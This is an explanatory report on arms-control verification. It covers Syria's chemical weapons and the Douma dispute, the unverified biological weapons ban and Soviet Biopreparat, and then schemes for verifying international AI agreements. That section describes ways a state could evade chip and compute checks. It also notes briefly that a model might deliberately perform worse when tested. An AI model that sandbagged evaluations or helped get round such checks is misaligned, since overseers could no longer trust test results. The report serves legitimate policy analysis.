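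Removing the declared stockpile was still worthwhile. There were few confirmed sarin attacks after 2014, and none came close to Ghouta in scale. But the deal did not stop the use of chlorine, which Syria could make or buy legally, and the government kept enough sarin or sarin ingredients to kill dozens of people in a morning.

### The OPCW starts naming perpetrators

In June 2018 the Convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia said this encroached on the Security Council's powers. The team created to do this issued its first report in April 2020, which blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that OPCW staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

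The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, along with everything else it had left out, but Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had done this to any country. The penalty was mild for a government that had gassed its own citizens. al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) points out that the treaty has no real enforcement mechanism, because it rests on the assumption that countries willing to join will also comply.

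### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, killed about 43 people. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before OPCW inspectors reached the scene. The fact-finding mission's final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. It described two yellow gas cylinders, one on a balcony above the bodies and one on a bed in another building.

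Leaked documents then showed that some of the agency's staff disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had examined the cylinders in Douma, wrote that they were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, complained that managers had rewritten a draft misleadingly. He said the chlorine compounds were present only in traces, which household bleach might explain. Toxicologists consulted in June 2018 had also doubted that chlorine could have made people collapse and foam at the mouth so quickly, but the final report left out their doubts. If the dissenters were right, rebels might have staged the scene, and the air strikes would have been a response to an attack that never happened.

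The OPCW published an inquiry into the leaks in February 2020. The agency said Henderson was not a member of the mission and had played only a minor supporting role, and that Whelan had left the agency in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Three outside experts had later studied the impacts separately and concluded that the damage was consistent with cylinders falling from the air. Henderson and his supporters answered that he had done important work at the scene, and the documents support this. The inquiry covered breaches of confidentiality, so it did not settle the scientific argument.

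The OPCW's team for identifying perpetrators did more to answer it. In January 2023, after almost two years of work, the team reported that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. It had commissioned new studies of the damage, examined flight evidence and considered whether somebody could have staged the attack. Its toxicologists thought that very concentrated chlorine could explain the symptoms. After Assad fell, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that officials had pressed them to deny that a gas attack had happened.

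The evidence now strongly favours a chlorine attack by the government. The dissenters had a better case about procedure than about the attack itself. The agency could have published the toxicologists' doubts in 2019 with its reasons for setting them aside, which would have left its critics less to leak. An independent team can no longer examine the two cylinders. Syria moved them without permission and said in 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them.

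### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's head visited Damascus and spoke of "eleven years of obstruction" by the old government, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025, and the new authorities arranged interviews with weapons experts who had worked for Assad.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes the position in late May 2026. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the agency had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. Its teams had visited more than 20 locations and thought that Syria should probably have declared at least four of them. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Inspectors had raised 26 problems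 with the declaration since 2014, and 19 were still unresolved.

The biggest find came that month, when a team discovered dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria amended its declaration in June. The items it reported included another facility, empty munitions and an ingredient for nerve agents, according to Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026).

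In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. According to *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (News, 2026), an American diplomat said the weapons awaiting destruction included empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, types linked to the attacks on Khan Sheikhoun and Ghouta. Assad's government had always denied both attacks. The empty rockets add to the evidence against it, though they don't prove who fired similar ones in 2013.

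The work continues. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in early November a team found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, and that by then Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

The new government has not been able to protect all the evidence. In January 2026 inspectors went to see 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo and learned that the cylinders had disappeared. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Some sites are mined. Threats to sites in Syria forced the OPCW's staff to leave in March, and Syria also says Israeli air strikes have halted some of the work.

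Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after completing the measures demanded in 2020. By late May 2026 it had completed none of them. But members had already authorised the Executive Council to consider partial progress, and by early September the Council had restored Syria's rights. Governments had decided to trust the new authorities before inspectors could confirm that the declaration was complete, much as they had trusted South Africa with its highly enriched uranium.

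### How much the earlier inspections missed

If all the suspected sites are real, Assad declared only about a fifth of the locations involved in his programme. That fraction probably exaggerates how much he hid, since some suspicions will prove mistaken and a storage shed counts the same as a factory. The quantity of weapons he hid is even less certain. The 42 destroyed bombs are about 2 percent of the 2,000 casings that Reuters reported missing in 2017. The air force may have used many of the others as conventional bombs, as Syria claimed, or they may still be in depots that nobody has searched.

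The earlier inspectors missed these weapons, but they knew roughly what was wrong, whereas in Libya they had been deceived. The OPCW had been reporting since 2014 that it could not accept Syria's declaration as accurate and complete, and its laboratory results had pointed to undeclared agents. But it could not search the country for proof, and the governments that read its monthly reports disagreed on what to do.

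## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

Syria hid its weapons from an agency with laboratories, inspectors and a declaration to check, but no such agency exists for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972, and its support office in Geneva still has only four full-time staff, none of them inspectors. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would increase the staff to seven.

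### Why the treaty had no inspections

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers saw little military use for weapons that act slowly and drift with the wind, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States therefore seemed to lose nothing by accepting a treaty without inspections. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968 and wanted the UN to investigate any alleged use. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, and the United States did not insist.

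The American reasoning assumed that Moscow also thought biological weapons were nearly worthless, so it would have no reason to cheat and poor detection would hardly matter. But if Moscow did value the weapons, the treaty gave it an opportunity to gain an advantage, because the United States had just disarmed and could not check Soviet compliance.

The treaty bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, as well as equipment for delivering them as weapons. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it defines a weapon by its purpose. The analyst Richard Guthrie points out in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that such a ban also covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet.

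A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia made the first formal complaint in October 2022, alleging that the United States was running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Council voted down Russia's call for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. Russia had produced no convincing evidence, but there was also no standing inspectorate that Ukraine could ask to clear its name.

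### Biopreparat

Within about two years of signing the ban, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. It did make some, which gave it a cover story for buying equipment and hiring biologists. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people, and that the armed forces and other ministries ran their own laboratories as well.

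One Soviet plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each. Alibek, who had run the plant, said it could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months if war threatened. American specialists saw the fermenters after Kazakhstan became independent. Some of Alibek's other claims, especially about particular weapons, rest largely on his word.

Western governments did not know how large the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Alibek followed him to the West in 1992. Satellites had photographed many of the sites for years, but a large fermentation plant looks much the same from above whatever it produces.

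### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

The one public warning had come in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. The Soviet explanation was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988 and persuaded some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had encouraged Nixon to give up biological weapons.

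Meselson kept asking to visit and finally led a team there in 1992. Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the city's Communist Party chief in 1979, had just admitted that the military was responsible. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes. Damage to lymph nodes in the victims' chests showed that they had inhaled the bacteria.

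The team also interviewed families and mapped where each victim had been in early April. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Meselson and his colleagues showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending about 4 km south of the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, and tainted meat would not have caused deaths along the wind's path. The team estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores.

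This was an excellent investigation, but it came thirteen years after the leak and was possible only because a new government let the team in. If the leak had happened at night with the wind blowing away from the city, there might have been no victims to map.

### The visits of the 1990s

After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and got a first round of visits. In January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat sites and saw aerosol-testing equipment that their hosts could not convincingly explain. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. Alibek, who was on the team, saw that the old weapons plants there were derelict.

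Britain, Russia and the United States announced a formal arrangement in September 1992. Russia admitted that the Soviet programme had broken the treaty and said that the programme had ended. Each side could visit the others' non-military biological sites at short notice, and visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments agreed on rules.

In 1993 and 1994 American and British teams visited several Russian civilian sites. Russia's return visits included two plants in the United States owned by the drug company Pfizer. One was on the site of a factory that the American government had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons, which left Pfizer answering to Russian inspectors for the site's history.

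The arrangement failed over the military sites. Washington and London most wanted to see Russia's three military laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk. Russia demanded equal access in return, including to American facilities in other countries. Matching the number of visits did not make the exchange even, because the United States had ended its weapons programme more than twenty years earlier and Russian teams were mostly looking at companies and defensive research. Talks petered out in the mid-1990s, and no foreign inspector has been inside the three laboratories since. Russia still wants BWC members to report on military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

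### Why inspectors cannot keep accounts of bacteria

As the Iraqi case showed, bacteria are hard to account for because they multiply. If a milligram of them doubled every hour with nothing to limit its growth, then after 30 hours it would weigh about a tonne:

0.001 g × 2³⁰ ≈ 1,070,000 g

A culture grows until the vessel is full or the nutrients run out, so the final amount depends on the fermenter and hardly at all on the size of the starting culture. Because one vial hidden in a freezer is enough to rebuild a stockpile, there is no useful biological equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards.

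An inspector could also learn little about a site's purpose from its equipment. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant would both need fermenters, centrifuges and freeze-dryers. Many legitimate laboratories keep dangerous microbes to develop vaccines and tests. The letters that killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001 contained only a few grams of anthrax, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory had sent them.

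Inspectors therefore look for things that don't fit, such as a vaccine plant that sells no vaccine, or a chamber for testing aerosols at a factory that makes animal feed. They can also follow purchases, which is how UNSCOM caught Iraq, which could not account for all the growth medium it had bought. Both methods work best on a large programme, because it involves more purchases and more activity that has to be explained.

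In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, biology combines low distinguishability with high integration. An inspector has to see a great deal to judge a site's purpose, and much of it is commercially valuable. This problem may be getting worse. The programme that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for an August 2026 meeting describes a drug industry in which process innovation and specialised expertise matter more than they did before the pandemic. An inspector's questions to staff about how a plant works would cover both.

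### The protocol

In 1991, BWC members asked government experts whether verification was feasible. The experts examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that no single one would be enough, but that some combinations would be useful. Members then set up the Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. Progress was slow, and the group's March 1997 draft still had square brackets, which mark disputed text, around the deadline for a state's first declaration and around the word "verification" (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997).

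By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete text of about 200 pages. Members would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new agency would visit declared sites, some chosen at random, and ask for an explanation when a declaration looked wrong. Any member could also request an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility.

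The draft gave hosts much more protection than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The host would decide how much the team saw on a random visit. A facility investigation would need the votes of a majority of the agency's executive council, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical convention does not.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, who later ran the removal of Libya's weapons equipment, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not accept the protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not make cheating easier to detect, because a government could make weapons at an undeclared site or clean up a declared one before a visit. He also argued that visits would expose honest countries' secrets. A team visiting a biodefence laboratory could learn which agents the country had no vaccine against, and a team visiting a drug company could learn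 how it grew its products. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rejection to concern about proprietary information, which was only part of his case.

Weeks later the New York Times revealed some of the work that the United States had reason to protect. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether a terrorist could do the same. American officials called both projects defensive, but a foreign inspector might have reported them as violations, so the administration's worry was well founded. The Nevada factory was also good evidence for the administration's other argument, since it showed how little a small producer needed.

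Supporters of the protocol, including most European governments, replied that it was meant to make cheating harder, and that nobody had expected it to catch every cheat. To hide a weapons programme in a big vaccine plant, a government would have had to prepare a false declaration, false records and a staff trained to repeat the same story to visitors. Moving the work to a secret site would have meant giving up the cover that Biopreparat had.

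A rough calculation suggests both sides were partly right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each declared site has a one in ten chance of a visit in any year, and that visitors to a site that is breaking the ban notice something wrong one time in five. Each such site then has a 2 percent chance of being discovered in any year.

| Guilty sites | Chance that visitors notice something within ten years |
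| --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 percent |
| 5 | 64 percent |
| 20 | 98 percent |

The risk would be reasonable for a state with one small laboratory but not for one that wanted another Biopreparat. These figures overstate the chance of detection because they treat each visit as an independent test, when a government that had fooled one team would know how to fool the next.

The visits were weak, as the complaint held, but the American government was partly responsible because it had pressed for several of the limits during the talks. The better criticism of Washington is that it rejected the whole approach without offering a tougher version. In December 2001 John Bolton proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up.

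### What trial inspections found

Several governments tested inspections during the talks. Britain held practice inspections at its own government and commercial sites in the early 1990s, and Canada and the Netherlands ran a joint trial at a large vaccine plant. The British found that inspectors could usually tell from a tour, interviews and records whether a site's equipment and staffing fitted its stated work. They also reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets, much as it does in chemical plants.

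The American drug industry's trade association still opposed routine visits, though it would accept investigations of a specific suspicion. Drug companies had more to lose from sampling than chemical companies did, because a swab could pick up living cells of a valuable strain, which a rival could then grow.

In 2001, Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, asked American industry and university scientists about the draft. They thought the proposed visits were too short and the teams too small to learn much, and they wanted the government to carry out serious trials before deciding. Unlike Mahley's criticism, theirs implies that stronger inspections might work.

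The trials are fairly good evidence of what an honest host gives up, but much weaker evidence of whether inspectors would catch a dishonest one, because the hosts cooperated and had nothing to hide. A proper test of detection would have measured how often inspectors found a mock weapons project that some hosts had been asked to conceal.

### The talks since 2022

For two decades after 2001, members discussed other subjects but not verification. Some exchanged voluntary annual reports on their laboratories, but many never sent one. In December 2022 a review conference agreed to create a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification as one of its seven subjects. The conference's president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, later said its main achievement was breaking a "21-year-old deadlock", according to a United Nations transcript.

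The group's chief proposal on verification is to create another working group, and it has not been negotiating inspections itself. The 2025 draft would have the new group study mandatory declarations, on-site and remote checks, ways of investigating accusations, and whether the treaty needs its own agency. It also encourages members to hold trial inspections with industry and report the results. The new group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner.

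Even this modest plan revived old disagreements. In February 2026 some delegations insisted that verification is useless unless legally binding, while others also wanted to allow voluntary measures. The United States proposed confining the new group to the treaty's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Others wanted it to cover the whole treaty, including the promise to share biotechnology for peaceful purposes. On 21 August the group accepted a Dutch compromise that follows the wording of the ban. The new group would discuss prohibited activities, then agents and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery, according to the United Nations transcript.

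By the end of that session, members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, up from about 60 percent in early February. That figure overstates how close the group was to success, because all the agreement is provisional until members adopt the whole report. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had also set aside some of the hardest questions, including how far single countries could block later decisions and what powers the treaty's annual meetings should have.

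Export controls were another point of dispute. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment, and exporters want to keep the right to refuse. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also describes these controls as deeply contested. Because the negotiating group works by consensus, a dispute about selling fermenters can block a decision about verification.

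Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected in recent sessions. His daily reports show that the United States has also held out, sometimes alone, on matters such as who may pay into a fund for poorer members and whether the treaty's scientific advisers should come from all regions.

The group had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Bencini warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Guthrie had heard some delegates talk of moving the effort to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no clause on sharing technology to argue about. But the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would be a better basis for investigating an attack than for inspecting a laboratory.

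## Proposals for verifying AI chips, data centres and training

The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and artificial intelligence (AI) has neither a treaty nor inspectors. But in the past few years researchers have worked out in some detail how governments might verify an AI agreement if they made one.

Most of this work concerns large general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. A developer *trains* a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. Using the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called *inference*. An agreement might limit how many chips a country has, ban training runs above a certain size, or forbid the release of a model that hasn't passed safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp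 and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing it widely.

Nearly all the proposals start from *compute*, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why. Advanced AI needs a great deal of compute, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips, and governments can withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data or a program. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Inspecting the model itself is not yet a good alternative, because even developers cannot reliably predict what a model will do from its inner workings.

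Compute is only a proxy for danger. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm that a training run stayed under a compute limit without anyone knowing whether the limit made the world safer.

### The main schemes

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three goals for governments: to locate AI chips, to confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and to confirm that safety test results are genuine. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. They assume that any cheater would be a government with ample resources.

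Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, separate declared uses of compute from undeclared ones, much as nuclear inspectors separate the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness. They propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But the layers are not fully independent, because the network taps and the sensors would both send their data to small clusters of computers that all sides trust, and a flaw in those clusters could defeat both.

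In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread a training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armed forces and spies use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. Their scheme would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre that both sides have checked. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even then.

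These reports broadly agree, but partly because they share contributors. Miles Brundage co-wrote the RAND and Oxford reports, Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, and both joined the expert discussion behind the UN brief. That brief also records wider disagreement, with estimates for building verification into hardware ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

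### Counting chips and proving where they are

Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once. They would visit a data centre, compare the chips with the owner's declaration, and install cameras to check that none are removed. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work compares this to inspections under the START treaty. These methods use existing technology, but they require a government to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

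The simplest way to evade the count is to leave some chips undeclared. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. That would work well for new chips, since so few factories make them, but owners would have to declare chips already sold.

American export controls show how hard it is to track chips. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes reports that the US Commerce Department had knowingly ignored the smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China. Chinese companies were also training models on chips in other countries' data centres, including in Malaysia and Thailand. A rule of 16 November 2026 restricts that access and requires companies in five countries to get American licences for advanced chips. An agreement between only the United States and China would have the same weakness, because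 either could rent computing power where inspectors had no right to go.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature made from a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A chip could seem further away than it is by delaying its reply, but it could not seem nearer. Timing replies to several servers narrows down the chip's location.

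The weak point of location checks is that engineers could extract a chip's key, put it in another device at the approved site and take the chip anywhere. According to MIRI, the security of current chips was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. Location checks that could withstand an attack by a government would therefore need better tamper-proofing, either in new chips or in a second processor attached to old ones. A country buying foreign chips would also have to believe that the location feature reported only a location and contained no hidden switch for turning the chip off.

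### Logging work and running some of it again

A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is doing. Under *compute accounting*, a data centre would log every job and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a banned job. Data centres could start keeping these logs now. Inspectors would check them by rerunning a random sample of jobs on trusted computers.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 pieces of work and 100 of the entries are false. If inspectors repeat 300 pieces chosen at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. Repeating them takes 3 percent of the original computing.

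Recognising a false entry is harder. Chips round their results, so the same calculation can come out slightly differently if they add the numbers in another order. Inspectors have to allow for these differences without accepting forged results. A host could also exaggerate how long a job took. If it logs ten hours for work that needed seven, a repeat run will still produce the logged result, but the host has three hours to use the chips for something else. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how long the job should take on that equipment. Baker and colleagues list both problems among those that still need research.

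The host will also want to keep its data and weights secret, so the Oxford scheme uses *cryptographic commitments*. A commitment works like a fingerprint of a file. It is short, reveals nothing about the contents, and would change if the file did. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes how verification hardware makes commitments to the data while the host's chips work. The other side receives only these commitments. Later the host brings the data to the neutral data centre, where a computer confirms that it matches the commitments, runs the agreed checks and releases only the results.

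The checks can also stay secret. A test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a host that saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass.

Inspectors can use a commitment to check that nobody has altered a file since the hardware recorded it, but not that the chips used that file. For that, they have to rely on the hardware that made the commitment. That hardware and the neutral data centre exist only as designs.

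Some Nvidia chips already on sale offer a weaker version called *confidential computing*, which lets agreed code run on data that the other party cannot see. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have used such technology to run code on data that each kept private, after all of them had inspected the code. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. In April 2026 he estimated that a more robust system was still a few years away.

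The same tools could help governments trust each other's safety tests by confirming that the tested model is the one in use and not a weaker substitute. But the tools cannot improve the tests themselves. A model might also deliberately perform worse when tested, and MIRI says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them.

### Watching power and network traffic

Without seeing any code, inspectors could use a power meter to measure how hard the chips are working and a network monitor to measure how much data passes between them. Both kinds of instrument exist, but a treaty would need versions that detect tampering and report remotely, and these still have to be developed. Engineers could fit them to existing data centres.

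These measurements cannot show what a chip is calculating. A host could disguise a training run by varying its power use to look like customer demand. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would have trouble telling jobs apart from the measurements unless the host temporarily let them see some of the code, so they could learn what each kind of job looks like.

They are more hopeful about limiting the network connection. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, whereas inference mostly sends text in and out. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but give each group only a slow connection to the outside.

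As an invented example, suppose the connection carries one megabyte a second, enough for more than 100,000 words. Updates for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would total two million megabytes and take 23 days to send once. An ordinary training run would be impractical under this limit. But a cheat who could compress the updates a hundredfold would need less than six hours to send them, and could train slowly by exchanging them only occasionally. Researchers are improving such methods for legitimate reasons, so a limit that works now may not work later.

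A more ambitious design attaches a secure processor to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the chip can contact. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to be able to bypass both built-in and attached devices until there is much more research.

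### Asking the people involved

A large training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report a violation. Whistle-blower programmes and interviews require no new technology, and governments have used both in other fields. An AI agreement could guarantee inspectors the right to interview named staff and give whistle-blowers a confidential way to contact the inspectors.

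Whether people reveal a violation depends on how many of them know about it and how loyal they are. A government could restrict a secret project to a few people who believe in it, coach them on their answers, or threaten their families. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the host's permission, but they may be unable to show other countries their evidence.

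### A fixed limit on training

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, used this figure to decide which runs developers had to report. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, partly because chips have to wait for data. In 100 days there are 8.64 million seconds:

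chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. The table assumes that they become three times as efficient each year.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for an equally capable model | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Share of a 100,000-chip data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 percent |
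| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 10 percent |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 percent |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1 percent |

After two years, a developer could use a ninth of the permitted computing to build the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. To keep that model out of reach, governments would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level, and they would be arguing over the right limit while companies kept their best algorithms secret.

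Lowering the limit also makes verification harder. At first, inspectors could rule out a banned run at the 100,000-chip data centre by accounting for three quarters of its chip-hours. Two years later they would have to account for about 97 percent. Missing chips would matter more as well. If inspectors were tracking five million chips (an invented number) and lost one in a thousand, the missing 5,000 would be far too few for the original run but more than enough to train the same model two years later. Newer chips are also faster than the H100, so a cheat would need fewer of them.

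The threefold rate is an assumption. A ban on large training runs might slow progress by making it harder to test new methods at full scale, but slower progress would only delay the problem.

A limit on the initial training run, or *pre-training*, also does not cover much of the training that developers do afterwards. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, and further training makes it more likely to repeat what succeeded. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, so a data centre doing this may look as if it is serving customers. A developer could also take an existing model and improve it in several stages, each below the limit. The limit would have to apply to the total computing behind a model, and inspectors would need to trace where its starting weights came from.

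Slow network connections would give some protection here, because the attempts could be sent out as text but the updated weights, which are much larger, would have to be sent back in. Chips built only for inference would give less protection. MIRI suggests designing chips that cannot be used for training, but these could still generate attempts for reinforcement learning. MIRI adds that a determined government might manage to train on the inference chips now on the market.

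Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer or by running many copies at once, so a limit on training no longer limits what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover inference and later stages of training. To verify compliance with rules on how people use a model, inspectors would have to know about every copy, which might be possible if strong security kept the weights inside a few closely watched data centres.

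Cheating with a hidden stock of chips is harder when a model needs a lot of computing power to run. A stock of 3,200 chips might be enough to train a banned model but not to run it for millions of users. The cheat would have to copy the weights to a larger data centre and disguise the work as something permitted, which would give inspectors another chance to detect it.

### The politics at the end of 2026

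None of the main arrangements that governments and AI companies made in 2026 provides for verification between states. The United States and China have come closest to discussing it. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments' descriptions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits but do not mention verification.

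On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods helps prepare for verification, since governments would have to agree on tests before checking each other's results. In mid-November the incident channel was still not operating and senior officials were contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

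Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The promise would be among the hardest to verify, because an outsider watching a missile launch could not tell whether an officer had weighed the decision or just approved a machine's recommendation. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper.

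In the same weeks, the United States tightened its chip controls with the rule of 16 November and signed a declaration with nine other countries that promises joint action against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Such cooperation could help governments keep track of chips, but it excludes China, which objected to closed groups. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

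Outside scrutiny has advanced further at American AI companies. In July, AI company staff wrote a letter asking for tools to control the pace of AI development. In September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

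Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms on which six METR staff work at Anthropic. They have desks at the company and use its internal tools. Anthropic withholds customer data, exchanges with its lawyers and, in most cases, the design of its models, because METR also works with competitors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require cuts in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

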